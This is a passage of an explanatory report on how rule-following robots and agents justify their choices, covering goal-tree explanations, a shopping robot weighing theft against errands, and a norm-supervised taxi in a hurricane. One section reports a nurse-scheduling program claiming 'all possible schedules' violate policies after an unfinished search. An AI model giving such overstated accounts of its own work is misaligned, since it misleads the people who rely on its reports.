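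Their example is an academic called Jo who is visiting another university and wants coffee. The kitchen has a free machine that makes bad coffee and needs a staff card. His colleague Ann has a good machine in her office, which he can use if she is in. A shop some way off sells very good coffee, but he needs money to buy it. Jo cares most about quality, then about saving money, then about distance.

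The program represents all this as a goal tree. The goal of getting coffee is at the top. The three options are below it, each labelled with its quality, cost and distance, and with a condition that must hold before the agent can choose it. Each option breaks down into a sequence of steps, such as going to the shop, paying and collecting the coffee. The agent acts by working down the tree. Wherever it reaches alternatives, it uses its preferences to pick one whose condition it believes holds.

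To answer "Why did you do that?", a second procedure goes back over the tree together with a record of what the agent did. It collects the conditions that had to hold for the action to be possible. For every choice between options that led to the action, it adds:

- the condition that made the chosen option available;
- the conditions that failed and so ruled out other options;
- for each option that was available but not taken, the fact that the agent preferred the one it took.

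If Ann is out and Jo has both a staff card and money, the resulting explanation is that he went to the shop because he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's, all things considered. The procedure can add the goal the action served, any later step it prepared for, and any option the agent had tried without success. For example, if Jo had gone to Ann's office and found that she had just left for a meeting, the explanation would include that failed attempt.

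There are much better grounds for calling such an explanation causal than any explanation the writers in the traffic study could offer. It contains the conditions and preferences that the agent consulted when it acted, and anyone can check them by changing one and running the agent again. But this holds only if the tree actually controlled the action. A fault elsewhere in the machine, like the care robot's malfunctioning speech unit, would not appear in the tree, and the procedure would still produce reasons for an action that the robot had not chosen.

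A care robot built this way would have told the daughter something like, "He was helping your mother in an emergency, and I preferred giving him the facts to keeping her condition private." This is more than people usually offer in a reason explanation, since it includes the alternative and how the robot ranked the two options, but it doesn't justify that ranking.

Winikoff and colleagues used two surveys to test which of these elements people want to hear. In one, 109 people recruited online learned which coffee the agent had fetched and ranked five explanations. They preferred the two that made a specific comparison or combined a valuing with beliefs, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", to those that cited only beliefs or a goal and beliefs. The bare statement "This is the best possible coffee available" came last, except among people who had seen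 the agent go to the shop, in which case it was true without qualification. In the other survey, about a software personal assistant, people preferred explanations that contained valuings, beliefs and desires, and did not favour the preparatory steps. Valuings were the element most strongly associated with a high ranking.

People want to hear about valuings, which is encouraging because valuings reveal an agent's priorities. But the surveys measured only what people preferred, not whether the explanations improved their understanding of the agent. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) notes that people expect explanations more after errors and surprises than after routine successes. Seeing a robot with several norms break one of them will often be such a surprise.

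### Can a learned policy have beliefs and desires?

Winikoff and colleagues can read an agent's goals off a tree because programmers put them there. A policy that a robot learns through reinforcement learning has no labelled goals. It is a function, usually a neural network with many parameters, that turns sensor readings into actions. One may therefore object that "it believed she had collapsed" describes nothing inside such a robot, and that explaining its behaviour by reasons is a fiction, even if people like such explanations.

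The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known defence of talking in this way. In his example, as Thellman and colleagues recount it, someone is trying to predict a chess computer's moves. Predicting them from the machine's physical state would take an impossible amount of calculation, and the best programs have become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. An opponent does best to treat the computer as a rational player who wants to win, and to work out what such a player would do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. On one reading, the stance is purely a tool, and using it doesn't commit anyone to the view that the computer really has beliefs and desires.

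That may be enough for prediction. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) quotes Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke, who know of no evidence that believing an agent's mental states are real makes people better or worse at predicting its behaviour. But this answer to the objection concedes too much. If the word "belief" need not correspond to anything in the machine, a reason explanation can predict the machine's behaviour without identifying what produced it.

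Datteri questions whether people can attribute beliefs to a robot without committing themselves to any view of what the robot is like. On a plausible understanding of "attribute", attributing a belief already involves such a view, though the view may vary. A realist thinks the robot literally has the belief. A fictionalist treats the belief as part of a story, like Donald Duck's anger. A reductionist thinks something non-mental in the robot makes it true to say that the robot has the belief. Datteri contrasts all three with someone who merely accepts talk of a robot's beliefs because it is useful, as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument.

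Reductionism is the better reply to the objection. "It believed she had collapsed" could refer to an internal state that arises when the sensors register a fall and persists when the robot looks away. The state would have to influence a range of actions, such as answering the neighbour, calling an ambulance and unlocking the front door, and those actions would have to stop if an engineer removed it. "It wanted to help her" could refer to whatever makes the robot try another means when one fails. Gyevnar and colleagues describe human goals similarly: a driver who intends to get home will take a different road if the usual one is closed, so the intention explains the arrival better than the route does. States like these are real and affect what the robot does, whether or not it feels anything. A policy trained by reward may or may not have them.

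Somebody therefore has to check whether each policy has these states. Suppose two trained robots both told the neighbour about the diabetes, but one has the states just described and the other has only learned to recite the medical record whenever it hears a thud followed by a question. They behaved identically that evening, and the daughter would have accepted "It thought he could help her" as an explanation in both cases, but it is true only of the first robot. An experimenter could tell them apart by dropping a heavy book and asking each robot a question, or by disabling its speech to see whether it sought help another way. With access to the network, the experimenter could also look for the supposed belief, alter it, and check whether the robot's various actions changed together.

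Desires are harder to identify than beliefs. Suppose the robot learned from human approval, and people approved when it helped. "It wanted to help her" and "It wanted approval" then predict the same behaviour whenever someone is there to approve. They predict different behaviour when the robot is alone with a patient who cannot speak, and unless someone has tested it in such a situation, nobody can tell which explanation is correct.

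## How can a robot derive a justification from its norms?

If designers write down a robot's norms, the robot can justify a choice without anyone first having to find beliefs and desires in it. It compares what it did with what it could have done and reports how each option fares under the norms. Questions about obligations often call for such a comparison. As van Berkel and Straßer (2024) note in *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialoque*, people may want to know why an agent ought to do one thing despite a seemingly conflicting obligation to do another. The daughter's full question to the care robot is of this kind. She wants to know why it told the neighbour when her mother's condition was confidential. To answer, the robot has to mention the norm it broke, which everyday reason explanations tend to leave out.

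Some robots plan everything they do from their norms, while others learn by reward and have the norms imposed on them from outside. Both can produce this kind of justification, but the norms account for more of a robot's choice when it plans from them.

### A shopping robot with two rules

*Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated robot that goes shopping for its owner. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The owner wants both, but the robot has only enough money for one. It can pick up, put down and buy items, and nothing stops it from leaving without paying.

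The robot has two rules. It must never leave the store while holding something it has not bought, and it must leave the store holding as many of the items as possible. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true at different times, the rules look like this:

- Theft rule: ⟨o⟩. **G** ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))
- Shopping rule: ⟨o⟩. **F** (leave ∧ holding(o))

The letter o stands for any item on sale. "Leave", "holding(o)" and "bought(o)" are statements that are true or false at each moment. The sign ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". **G** means that what follows is true now and at every later moment, and **F** means that it is true now or at some later moment. So the theft rule requires that the robot never leave while holding an item it has not bought. The shopping rule requires that at some moment the robot leave while holding the item. The notation also has **X**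 for "at the next moment" and **U** for "until", which these two rules do not use.

The angle brackets mark o as a "costly" variable, which means the robot counts the items for which a rule fails. Without them, a rule would be either kept or broken, and stealing two things would be no worse than stealing one. The count is the rule's violation cost for a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of actions and situations. The costs of the main trajectories open to the robot are as follows.

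| Trajectory | Cost under the theft rule | Cost under the shopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 (the watch) |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 (the glasses) |
| Pick up both, buy only the watch and leave | 1 (the glasses) | 0 |
| Pick up both, buy neither and leave | 2 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

No trajectory has a cost of zero under both rules, so the robot faces a norm conflict. It resolves the conflict using each rule's weight, a number of zero or more, and priority, a whole number. If the rules share a priority, the robot multiplies each cost by the rule's weight, adds up the results and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. If their priorities differ, it compares costs under the highest-priority rule first and uses lower-priority rules only to break ties.

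The theft rule has priority 1 and the shopping rule has priority 0. Buying the glasses doesn't violate the theft rule and stealing them violates it once, so the robot chooses the honest trajectory without using the weights. If the two rules had the same priority, the robot would compare their weights, because the honest trajectory violates the shopping rule once and the trajectory with one theft violates the theft rule once. The robot would then steal whenever the shopping rule had the greater weight.

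*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) describes weights as exchange rates. The care robot's penalties are 3 for a breach of confidentiality and 10 for a failure to help, so four breaches of confidentiality would outweigh one failure to help. If the rules instead have separate priorities, no number of lesser breaches can outweigh a greater one. A designer could get the same effect by giving the more important rule an enormous weight, but would have to know in advance how many lesser breaches might add up against it. The designer may not know, for example, how many items a shop will stock.

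The outranked rule still counts here, so the robot's priorities do not implement the philosophers' idea that some moral reasons silence others, though they may seem to. When someone asks the robot which rules it broke, it replies that it did not leave the store with the watch, which the outranked rule required it to do. It admits the breach before defending it, as a defendant might.

The robot can plan like this because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it knows exactly what each action will do. Before acting, it works out the best result it can reach from every possible situation, and then it follows the best plan. Here it picks up the glasses, buys them and leaves, though the watch would have been an equally good choice.

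### Answering a "why" question

The owner now asks why the robot did not leave the store with everything. Kasenberg and colleagues set out how the robot finds an answer:

1. It checks whether the question assumes something false. If the owner asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether things could have gone otherwise. To do this, it sets its ordinary rules aside and plans with a single aim, which is to make the thing asked about untrue. If no plan achieves this, the robot says so. For example, it could not have bought everything, because it did not have the money.
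3. If some plan does achieve it, the robot restores its ordinary rules, adds this aim as a new rule with the highest priority of all, and plans again. The result is a counterfactual trajectory, and the robot compares its costs with those of what it actually did.

For the owner's question, the new rule is to leave with both items. The robot could satisfy it by stealing one item or both, but the theft rule still applies at a lower priority, so the planner selects the trajectory with one theft. That trajectory violates the theft rule once, while the actual one doesn't violate it. The robot therefore answers that it could have left with everything, "but that would have broken more important rules".

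If the owner asks for details, the robot answers that it would have picked up both items, paid for the watch and walked out, taking the glasses without buying them. If the owner asks how that would have been worse, the robot replies that taking the unbought glasses is worse than failing to bring the watch. This last reply only states the robot's priorities, and the robot can give no further reason for them.

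Comparing the robot's honest purchase with the best alternative is a fair test, whereas comparing it with stealing everything in the shop would make it look good too easily. If even the best way of bringing both items scores worse than what the robot did, then every other way does too. The comparison therefore shows that, given the robot's rules, priorities and model of the shop, it could not have brought both items and scored better. It does not show whether the rule against theft should take priority over the shopping.

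The result is also bound to favour the robot, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that it has already followed the best plan available under its rules. They therefore provide no reply for when the alternative would have been better, which a robot would need if it had made a mistake or its planner had a bug.

Another gap appears when two options tie. When someone asks why the robot bought the glasses, it replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and on request it describes buying the watch instead. This is a fair justification, since neither purchase was better than the other, but it does not explain why the robot chose the glasses, because it omits whatever in the planner broke the tie.

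The 2020 version of the system also stores the smallest set of facts that proves each violation. Three facts from a single moment prove the theft: the robot has left, it is holding the glasses, and it has not bought them. Proving that the robot failed to bring the watch takes a fact from every moment, because it could have satisfied the rule at any of them. The robot does not mention these facts in its replies, but anyone who doubted an answer could check them against a record of what happened.

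In a related demonstration in *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the user can change the robot's rules by talking to it, either for real or as a supposition. When the user asks it to suppose that it did not have to bring everything, it replies that it would have left the store and broken no rules. As in the asparagus test, removing the shopping rule changes the plan, so the rule did affect the choice. By default, though, each new rule outranks all the old ones, so a user who deleted the shopping rule and then restored it would place it above the ban on theft. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that a later version could show the user what it would do with the new rule at different priorities and ask which is best.

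The computation time for replanning grows exponentially with the number of rules, and a conference poster on the system, also titled *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, calls the planner "impractical for nontrivial domains". The method also requires a deterministic world. If an action can have several outcomes, the robot has no single alternative trajectory to compare with its own, and it would need a way to explain a bad result that was only bad luck.

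A recent scheduling program shows what can go wrong when the search for the best alternative is too hard. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) applies the same basic method to a program that assigns hospital nurses to shifts under twenty rules. Overriding a nurse's preference adds a penalty of 3 points. Understaffing a shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, so a shift that is one nurse short adds as much as overriding two preferences. If someone asks why a nurse called Zelda had a certain Saturday off, the program finds a sound answer by forbidding that day off and planning again. The new schedule has a penalty of 3 points, because Zelda's first day off each week should be a Saturday.

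The program had more trouble explaining why another nurse, Howard, did not get the day shift on 8 February. When it had to give him that shift, it could not finish searching for the best schedule. It stopped after five seconds and used the latest schedule it had found, in which a nurse called Yanni lost her preferred shift. Its explanation still included the claim that "all possible schedules" would violate policies, which an unfinished search cannot support, with only a note that other schedules might violate different policies. Twelve people read both explanations. Five wanted more information about Howard's shift, and three wanted more about Zelda's.

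### Did readers find the answers helpful?

The shopping robot has to turn formulas into English to state its answers. The program moves the "not" in the theft rule to the front, makes "leave" the main verb, and attaches the other conditions with "while" and "which". In the resulting first-person sentence, the robot denies leaving the store with anything unpaid for. The method covers only a fragment of the logic, and Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula has a coherent English version.

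They tested the answers on 89 people recruited online. Each person read five transcripts of someone questioning the robot, and the study compared three versions of the robot's replies:

- The full version used the replies described above, including the details of the alternative and the rules it would have broken.
- The short version used handwritten replies that gave no such details, such as "The alternative would have broken more important rules."
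- The raw version had the same content as the full one, but inserted the rules almost untranslated, as in "always not leave the store and holding thing and not bought thing".

After each transcript, readers rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale: "I understand what the robot is trying to communicate", "I understand how the robot makes decisions", and "I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way".

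| Rating | Overall effect of version | Full against raw | Full against short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the message | F(2,86) = 14.26, p < .001 | p < .001 | p < .001 |
| Understanding the decisions | F(2,86) = 16.82, p < .001 | p < .001 | p = .001 |
| Trust | F(2,86) = 5.70, p = .005 | p = .004 | p = .060 |

The full version scored higher in every significant comparison, and the short and raw versions did not differ significantly from each other. The version people read accounted for about a quarter of the variation in each of the two ratings of understanding and 12% of the variation in trust.

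The comparison between the full and short versions is the most interesting for justification, and it is the only one that missed significance. The short version asserts that more important rules were at stake without saying which, so this comparison tests whether the details increase trust. The comparison with the raw version mainly shows that people prefer English to something like computer code. The result for the short version (p = .060) leaves open whether the details matter, since there may be an effect that 89 people were too few to confirm. The 2019 paper nevertheless concludes that the study confirmed its hypothesis that people would trust the full version more than either of the others. The 2020 paper more carefully reports an advantage in trust over only one of them. It adds that the study does not support the explanation algorithm as such, because all three versions relied on the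 same algorithm and differed mainly in wording.

The second rating also measures whether people felt they understood the robot's decisions. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do in another shop, which would have tested their actual understanding. In one respect, the short version was more informative than the full one. When asked why it had bought the glasses, the robot in the short version began its reply with "For no rule-related reason", which makes clear that the rules did not determine its choice.

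### The Normative Narrator

The shopping robot needs a complete model of its world, which robots trained by reinforcement learning usually lack. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) adds a separate module to such an agent. The module restricts what the agent may do and explains why it allowed one action and not another.

The agent has learned a score for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward it can expect from then on. Left alone, it takes the action with the highest score. With the Narrator attached, each step goes as follows:

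1. The agent sends the Narrator its current situation and the actions available.
2. For each action, the Narrator lists the facts that would hold if the agent took it. It adds background knowledge, such as which square of the map a move north leads to, and the norms.
3. A logic program works out which obligations and prohibitions would apply, and counts the violations. Each unmet obligation counts as one, and so does each breached prohibition.
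4. The Narrator keeps the actions with the fewest violations.
5. If several actions remain and they all violate something, the Narrator can compare the values that the violated norms serve. It drops the actions that go against the more important value.
6. The agent chooses from whatever is left.

Each norm states either what counts as what, for example that a hurricane counts as an emergency, or what the agent must or must not do. The user can attach a plain English sentence to each norm, and the Narrator builds its explanation from these sentences.

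The Narrator can also work during training, when it lets the agent take any action but subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each one the Narrator would have excluded. Over time the agent learns to avoid such actions by itself.

### The taxi in the hurricane

Neufeld and van Berkel demonstrate the system on a simulated taxi that picks up passengers and drops them off in a small maze. In their version, rain can turn into a hurricane, and the map has a shelter and a home. The shelter always counts as a safe place, and the home counts as one unless there is a risk of flooding.

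The taxi has two pairs of obligations. If it has a passenger, it must be at the passenger's destination, and if it isn't there, it must head there. If there is an emergency, it must be at a safe place, and if it isn't at one, it must head towards one. The second obligation in each pair is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning one that takes effect only when the agent has violated another. The taxi needs these because it can't reach the destination the moment a passenger gets in, so it starts every trip violating the first obligation. The first pair serves a value that Neufeld and van Berkel call Duty, and the second serves Safety, which ranks higher.

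In the example, a passenger asks a taxi to go east to a hotel during a hurricane. The taxi goes west towards a shelter instead, and the passenger demands to know why. These are the violations for the three actions that tied for the lowest count:

| Obligation | West | East or north |
|---|---|---|
| Be at a safe place | Violated | Violated |
| Head towards a safe place | Met | Violated |
| Be at the destination | Violated | Violated |
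| Head towards the destination | Violated | Met |
| Total violations | 3 | 3 |

Counting cannot settle this case, so the ranking of values decides it.

The Narrator's answer has two tiers, a structure Neufeld and van Berkel take from R. H. Johnson's theory of argument. The first tier gives the reasons that bear on each action. For going west, it lists plain facts (the taxi would be heading towards the shelter), facts that depend on a norm about what counts as what (there is an emergency), the obligations in force (to be at a safe place, among others), and the number of violations (three). It gives a similar list for each other action.

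The second tier explains why the opposing reasons were outweighed. It first traces how each obligation arose. There is a hurricane, which counts as an emergency, so the taxi must be at a safe place. It isn't at one, so it must head towards one, and going west does this. The taxi also has a passenger, so it must be at the destination. It isn't there, so it must head towards it, and going west does not do this. The second tier then compares the values. Going east or north promotes Duty but opposes Safety, and going west does the reverse. Safety outranks Duty, so the taxi must go west.

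This answer addresses the passenger's complaint directly by identifying the duty to the passenger that the taxi violated, the obligation that took priority, and the ranking that decided between them. It shows which norms the Narrator applied and how the alternatives scored. Like the shopping robot's answer, it assumes the ranking without justifying it.

Neufeld and van Berkel had to change the norms to create this conflict. Their full set includes a permission to be away from the destination in an emergency, which cancels the duty to the passenger while the hurricane lasts. With this permission, going west would violate one obligation and going east would violate two, so the taxi would go west based on the number of violations alone. It would behave the same way under either set of norms, but the justification would change from overriding its duty to the passenger for the sake of safety to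 having no such duty at the time. A passenger who heard only the second justification would not learn that the designers had given safety precedence by writing an exception into the norms.

The order of the steps also matters. The shopping robot applies its priorities first and adds up costs only among rules of equal priority. The Narrator counts violations first, treating them all equally, and uses its ranking only to break ties. If the designers added another norm serving Duty, such as an obligation to follow the passenger's directions, going west would violate four obligations and going east three. The Narrator would then exclude west before comparing any values, and the taxi would drive into the hurricane even though its designers had ranked Safety above Duty. A careful reader could see this from an explanation that gave the counts, but someone who knew only the ranking would expect the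 taxi to go west.

Neufeld and van Berkel also measured how the full set of norms, including the permission, affected the taxi's work. They took an agent trained for two million steps and ran it for 100 episodes with the Narrator and 100 without it.

| | Without the Narrator | With the Narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers delivered | 98% | 55% |
| Average violations: be at a safe place | 10.01 | 7.98 |
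| Average violations: head towards a safe place | 6.97 | 0.0 |
| Average violations: be at the destination | 2.66 | 6.24 |
| Average violations: head towards the destination | 0.39 | 0.0 |

The Narrator eliminated every failure to head in a required direction, and the sum of the four averages fell from about 20 to about 14. But deliveries fell from 98% to 55%, and the taxi violated the obligation to be at the destination more than twice as often. Neufeld and van Berkel explain that the taxi sometimes waited at a safe place for so long that the episode ended before it could finish the job. Some lost deliveries are acceptable because the taxi should shelter from hurricanes, but others may have been avoidable, and the figures do not show how many.

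### When the norms leave a choice open

In the hurricane example, only one action remained after the Narrator's checks, so the norms determined the choice. Often several actions remain. The Narrator compares values only when every remaining action violates a norm, so if three actions violate none, it passes all three to the agent. The agent then takes the one with the highest learned score, as Neufeld (2024) explains in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, a paper on the module from which the Narrator developed.

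Suppose two roads lead to the shelter, and the taxi takes the one that passes a busy hotel because it has learned that new passengers are worth a reward. The Narrator can fully answer a passenger who asks why the taxi didn't head for the destination, but if the passenger asks why the taxi took that road, the Narrator can only say that the norms allowed it. That answer is true and justifies the choice under the norms, but it is only part of a causal explanation. The rest of the explanation is in the learned scores, which the Narrator does not explain.

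Even a norm that rules out an action may have made no difference to what the agent did. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested an earlier version of the module on the video game Pac-Man, with a norm against eating ghosts. One agent had learned to avoid ghosts altogether, and another to eat them whenever the game made them edible. Over 100 games, the norm reduced the second agent's average from 1.70 ghosts per game to none. The first agent ate 0.05 ghosts per game without the norm and 0.03 with it. If either agent turned away from a ghost, the module could truthfully report that eating ghosts was against the norms. The norm would usually be the cause if the agent had learned to eat ghosts. The other agent would nearly always have turned away anyway, so the norm would justify its move without explaining it. An engineer could tell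 these cases apart by recording which action the agent would have taken with the module switched off.

Because the agent learns separately from the module, it can also get into avoidable conflicts between norms. Neufeld describes a self-driving car that plans its route without regard to the norms and comes to a private road it must not enter. If the street leading there is one-way, the car has to break a rule, either by driving on or by reversing. An explanation given at that moment could accurately show that every available action violated a norm and that the car chose the least bad. It would leave out that a different route would have avoided the problem, because the module compares only the actions available at the current step. The shopping robot compares whole trajectories, so it would find the other route if someone asked about it.

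One remedy is to build the norms into the learning. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes an agent that treats each norm as a separate objective, with a ranking to settle conflicts, and learns to minimise violations over time. In a test on a grid map, the agent had to avoid dangerous areas and reach a market by a deadline, and the deadline ranked higher. It crossed a dangerous area once because it could not have reached the market otherwise. Later it could have collected more resources by crossing another, but it took the safe path.

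An agent that looks ahead like this is harder to explain because it may break a norm now to avoid breaking several later. Comparing actions only at the current step would make that look like a mistake. To justify the breach, the robot would have to show how many violations it expected from each course of action. The Narrator cannot yet do this, and Neufeld and van Berkel list it as future work.

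## Does following its own priorities show that a robot chose acceptably?

The shopping robot and the Normative Narrator both defend a choice by citing a ranking that they cannot defend. In *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (2019), the AI researcher Pat Langley gives some reason to think that this may be enough. Langley says a system has explainable agency if it can give the reasons for its activities on request, normative agency if it follows its society's norms as far as possible, and justified agency if it "follows society's norms and explains its activities in those terms". Langley hypothesizes that any system with the first two abilities will also have the third. If so, designers whose agent can already explain how it pursues its goals need only encode norms in much the same way as goals for the agent to be able to justify itself.

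Langley's main example is a man who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. He speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on a pavement, though he takes care not to hit other cars. Afterwards he explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so reaching the hospital quickly took priority over courtesy or traffic law. Most people would accept this as a justification. Its form is the same as that of the shopping robot's answer, because the man names the norms he broke and what he ranked above them.

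Langley also requires the explanation to be true. If nobody can interpret how an agent decides, its designers might settle for a plausible rationalisation composed afterwards. Langley accepts only "genuine insights into why the agent took its actions" and concludes that opaque policies learned from large training sets cannot meet this requirement. As it plans, the agent should record the alternatives it considers and how it rates them, then answer later questions from that record.

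Langley presents the hypothesis as something to test, not as a consequence of the definitions. Norms may need richer explanations than goals do, or questions about norms may call for new kinds of answer. Kasenberg and colleagues describe their shopping robot as putting Langley's definition into practice, so it is a natural system to test.

### Reversing the shopping robot's priorities

The following thought experiment is this report's own, but its outcome follows from Kasenberg and colleagues' procedure. The robot keeps its two rules with their priorities swapped, so that leaving the store with both items now outranks not stealing. It still has money for only one item. The shopping rule requires it only to leave with both items, not to pay for them, so it can satisfy the rule by stealing. Among the trajectories on which the robot leaves with both, the theft rule favours the one with the fewest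 thefts. The robot therefore picks up both items, buys the watch and walks out without paying for the glasses.

The owner asks why it left with something it had not bought. The robot could have acted otherwise, so it plans again with a new top rule against leaving with anything unpaid. The best it can then do is buy one item and leave the other behind. That would break the shopping rule once, whereas the actual trajectory did not break it, and the shopping rule now comes first. The template therefore produces the answer that the robot could have avoided leaving with unpaid goods, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the owner asks how that would have been worse, the robot replies that failing to bring an item is worse than taking one without paying. (The owner has to ask about unpaid goods in general. If she asked only why it stole the glasses, the robot would say that it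 could have avoided this without breaking more important rules, because it could have bought the glasses and stolen the watch.)

Everything in these answers is true. The rules the robot cites did determine its choice, so its account meets Langley's requirement of genuine insight and is not a rationalisation. The account explains the theft and shows that it was consistent with the robot's ranking. It does not justify the theft, because it gives no reason to think the ranking is a good one. The honest robot's account gives no such reason either, but people accept it because they already believe that stealing is worse than leaving an errand unfinished. They accept the hospital driver's account because they already share his priorities too. A man who ran the same red lights to catch the start of a football match could also truthfully say that getting there had a higher priority for him than traffic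 law, but most people would not share that priority.

Langley could reply that the thieving robot was never a normative agent, because its society ranks the ban on theft above an errand. This saves the hypothesis, but it means that a system counts as following society's norms only if it also ranks them as society does. Society accepts both of the thieving robot's rules, and the honest robot would list the same two if asked which rules it follows, so only the ranking disqualifies the thief. Somebody other than the robot has to check whether its ranking matches society's.

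Moral scores for AI systems depend on a ranking in the same way. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses four "morality chains", which list norms from highest to lowest priority and weight them so that the higher ones dominate the score. One chain puts avoiding direct personal harm above minimising total harm. The same choice may score high on one chain and low on another.

### Justifying an act and justifying the rule behind it

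The American political philosopher John Rawls drew the relevant distinction for criminal law in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). He imagines a boy asking his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday. The father answers that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put each other in jail at all, the father needs a different kind of answer, such as that jail protects good people from bad ones. The first is a judge's answer, which applies the law to what the man did, while the second is a legislator's, which concerns whether having such a law is good for society.

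A judge can apply a law correctly even when the law is indefensible. Rawls imagines a practice called "telishment", in which officials may arrange the conviction of an innocent man during a crime wave if they think society will benefit. An official who followed every rule of this practice could defend a conviction as a judge would. But Rawls argues that the practice itself would be very hard to justify, because little would restrain the officials and nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty. The shopping robot can answer only as a judge, by citing its priorities. When its owner asks how the alternative would have been worse, she is asking a legislator's question about whether those priorities are justified, and the robot only restates them.

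Knoks and Slavkovik draw a similar distinction in moral explanation. If someone asks why you ought to donate to Doctors Without Borders, you can answer that people are dying. If they then ask why that is a reason to donate, a utilitarian will cite consequences and a Kantian will cite dignity, though both accept the first answer. A machine could likewise name the right considerations without settling why they are reasons.

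Knoks and Slavkovik sort normative concepts into four main families.

| Family | Examples | What the concepts describe |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic | right, wrong, required, forbidden | Actions, without degrees |
| Evaluative | good, bad, better, worse | Actions and outcomes, by degree |
| Fittingness | justified, appropriate, warranted | An agent's response to a situation |
| Reason-related | a reason for, a reason against | How a fact bears on an action |

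Justification belongs to the family of fittingness concepts. Knoks and Slavkovik, borrowing a phrase from the philosophers Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, say that a justified response "gets things right". Someone who donates because people are dying gets things right, but someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not, even though the money helps the same patients. This standard is stricter than asking whether the action was right, because it also covers what the agent was responding to. The thieving robot responded to relevant facts, including what its owner wanted and what it had paid for, but it failed to get things right because it gave those facts the wrong importance.

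This analysis also shows why the fact that a robot maximized its reward does not justify its choice. A reward function does supply a standard, and Knoks and Slavkovik allow that we can call actions good or bad relative to it. But the standard in an ordinary reinforcement-learning system resembles self-interest, and what is best for an agent may be morally wrong. An agent that maximizes its reward has only done well by whatever standard its designers chose, and the same would be true of a robot they had rewarded for stealing. A reward is also a single number, whereas moral reasons are of different kinds, such as promises and harms.

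### Where could a ranking get its authority?

The simplest reason to accept a robot's ranking of norms is that someone entitled to instruct the robot chose it. Neufeld and van Berkel have the user supply the Narrator's norms, and Kasenberg and colleagues let a user add a rule to the shopping robot by telling it "you must". This makes it clear whom to ask about a norm. An owner may also reasonably decide many things, such as whether the robot should buy the glasses or the watch, but she cannot authorise it to take the shopkeeper's goods, because they are not hers. Norm conflicts often affect other people's interests in this way. Knoks and Slavkovik note that research on norm-following systems typically starts from norms that are merely stipulated to be moral. Such a stipulation does not show that the norms are acceptable, because a thief could stipulate the same about his own.

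A community's norms have wider authority, since they also protect the shopkeeper. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) argue in *Explaining in Time* that when a social robot does something unexpected, its justification should refer to socially accepted principles. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and makes justification relative to a group, so that one thing justifies another if the group's norms of reasoning make it acceptable to say so. One group may demand empirical evidence where another accepts an appeal to intuition. Almost any actual community would reject the thieving robot's answer as a justification.

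The strongest objection is that whole communities can accept bad norms. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the theory, counts arbitrariness among the key features of human norms. Arbitrariness is harmless when a norm settles whether people greet each other with a handshake or a kiss. But some societies have ranked slaveholders' property above the freedom of the people they enslaved. A robot that returned a runaway to slavery could not have justified this by citing the ranking, however widely people accepted it.

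Learning a ranking from behaviour adds another problem, because what people do does not establish what they ought to do. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* proposes inferring the relative importance of norms from what an agent does, so that designers need not supply each weight themselves, as an earlier method required. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) rejects the premise that machines ought to reflect the values people display, because people regularly behave badly. Trainers who filter out the bad behaviour are relying on principles of their own, which they then have to defend. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a preference may express a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and that more data of the same kind cannot settle which. These objections have less force against norms that people endorse on reflection, since many people who pad their expenses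 still think stealing is wrong. But people can also endorse bad norms on reflection, as some defenders of slavery did.

### Justifying a decision from shared principles

Another approach starts from principles that the audience already accepts. Boixel and Endriss (2020) developed it for voting in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, and they cite Langley's definition as consistent with theirs. Suppose two friends are choosing a restaurant. One ranks the options A, B, C and the other ranks them B, A, C. A tie between A and B follows from a few principles, which voting theorists call axioms. Both friends prefer A to C, so C should not win. If the friends count equally and the restaurants count equally, A and B are in the same position, so either both win or neither does. Since at least one option has to win, A and B both win.

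Boixel and Endriss require a justification to meet four conditions:

- The explanation must force the outcome and contain no unnecessary steps.
- Each step must be an instance of one of the general axioms it relies on.
- Those axioms must come from a list that suits the audience.
- At least one voting rule must satisfy all of those axioms together.

The same set of axioms can never justify two different outcomes for the same votes. If it could, a voting rule that satisfied the axioms would have to give both outcomes at once.

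This is a better model of justification than the robot's answer, because it starts from premises that the listener holds. It also makes it easy to find the missing premise, a principle about which rule gives way. If we treat the shopping robot's two rules as axioms without priorities, nothing it can do in that shop satisfies both, so the last condition fails. The audience would have to accept such a principle as well, and the shopkeeper would never accept the thief's, even if the owner did.

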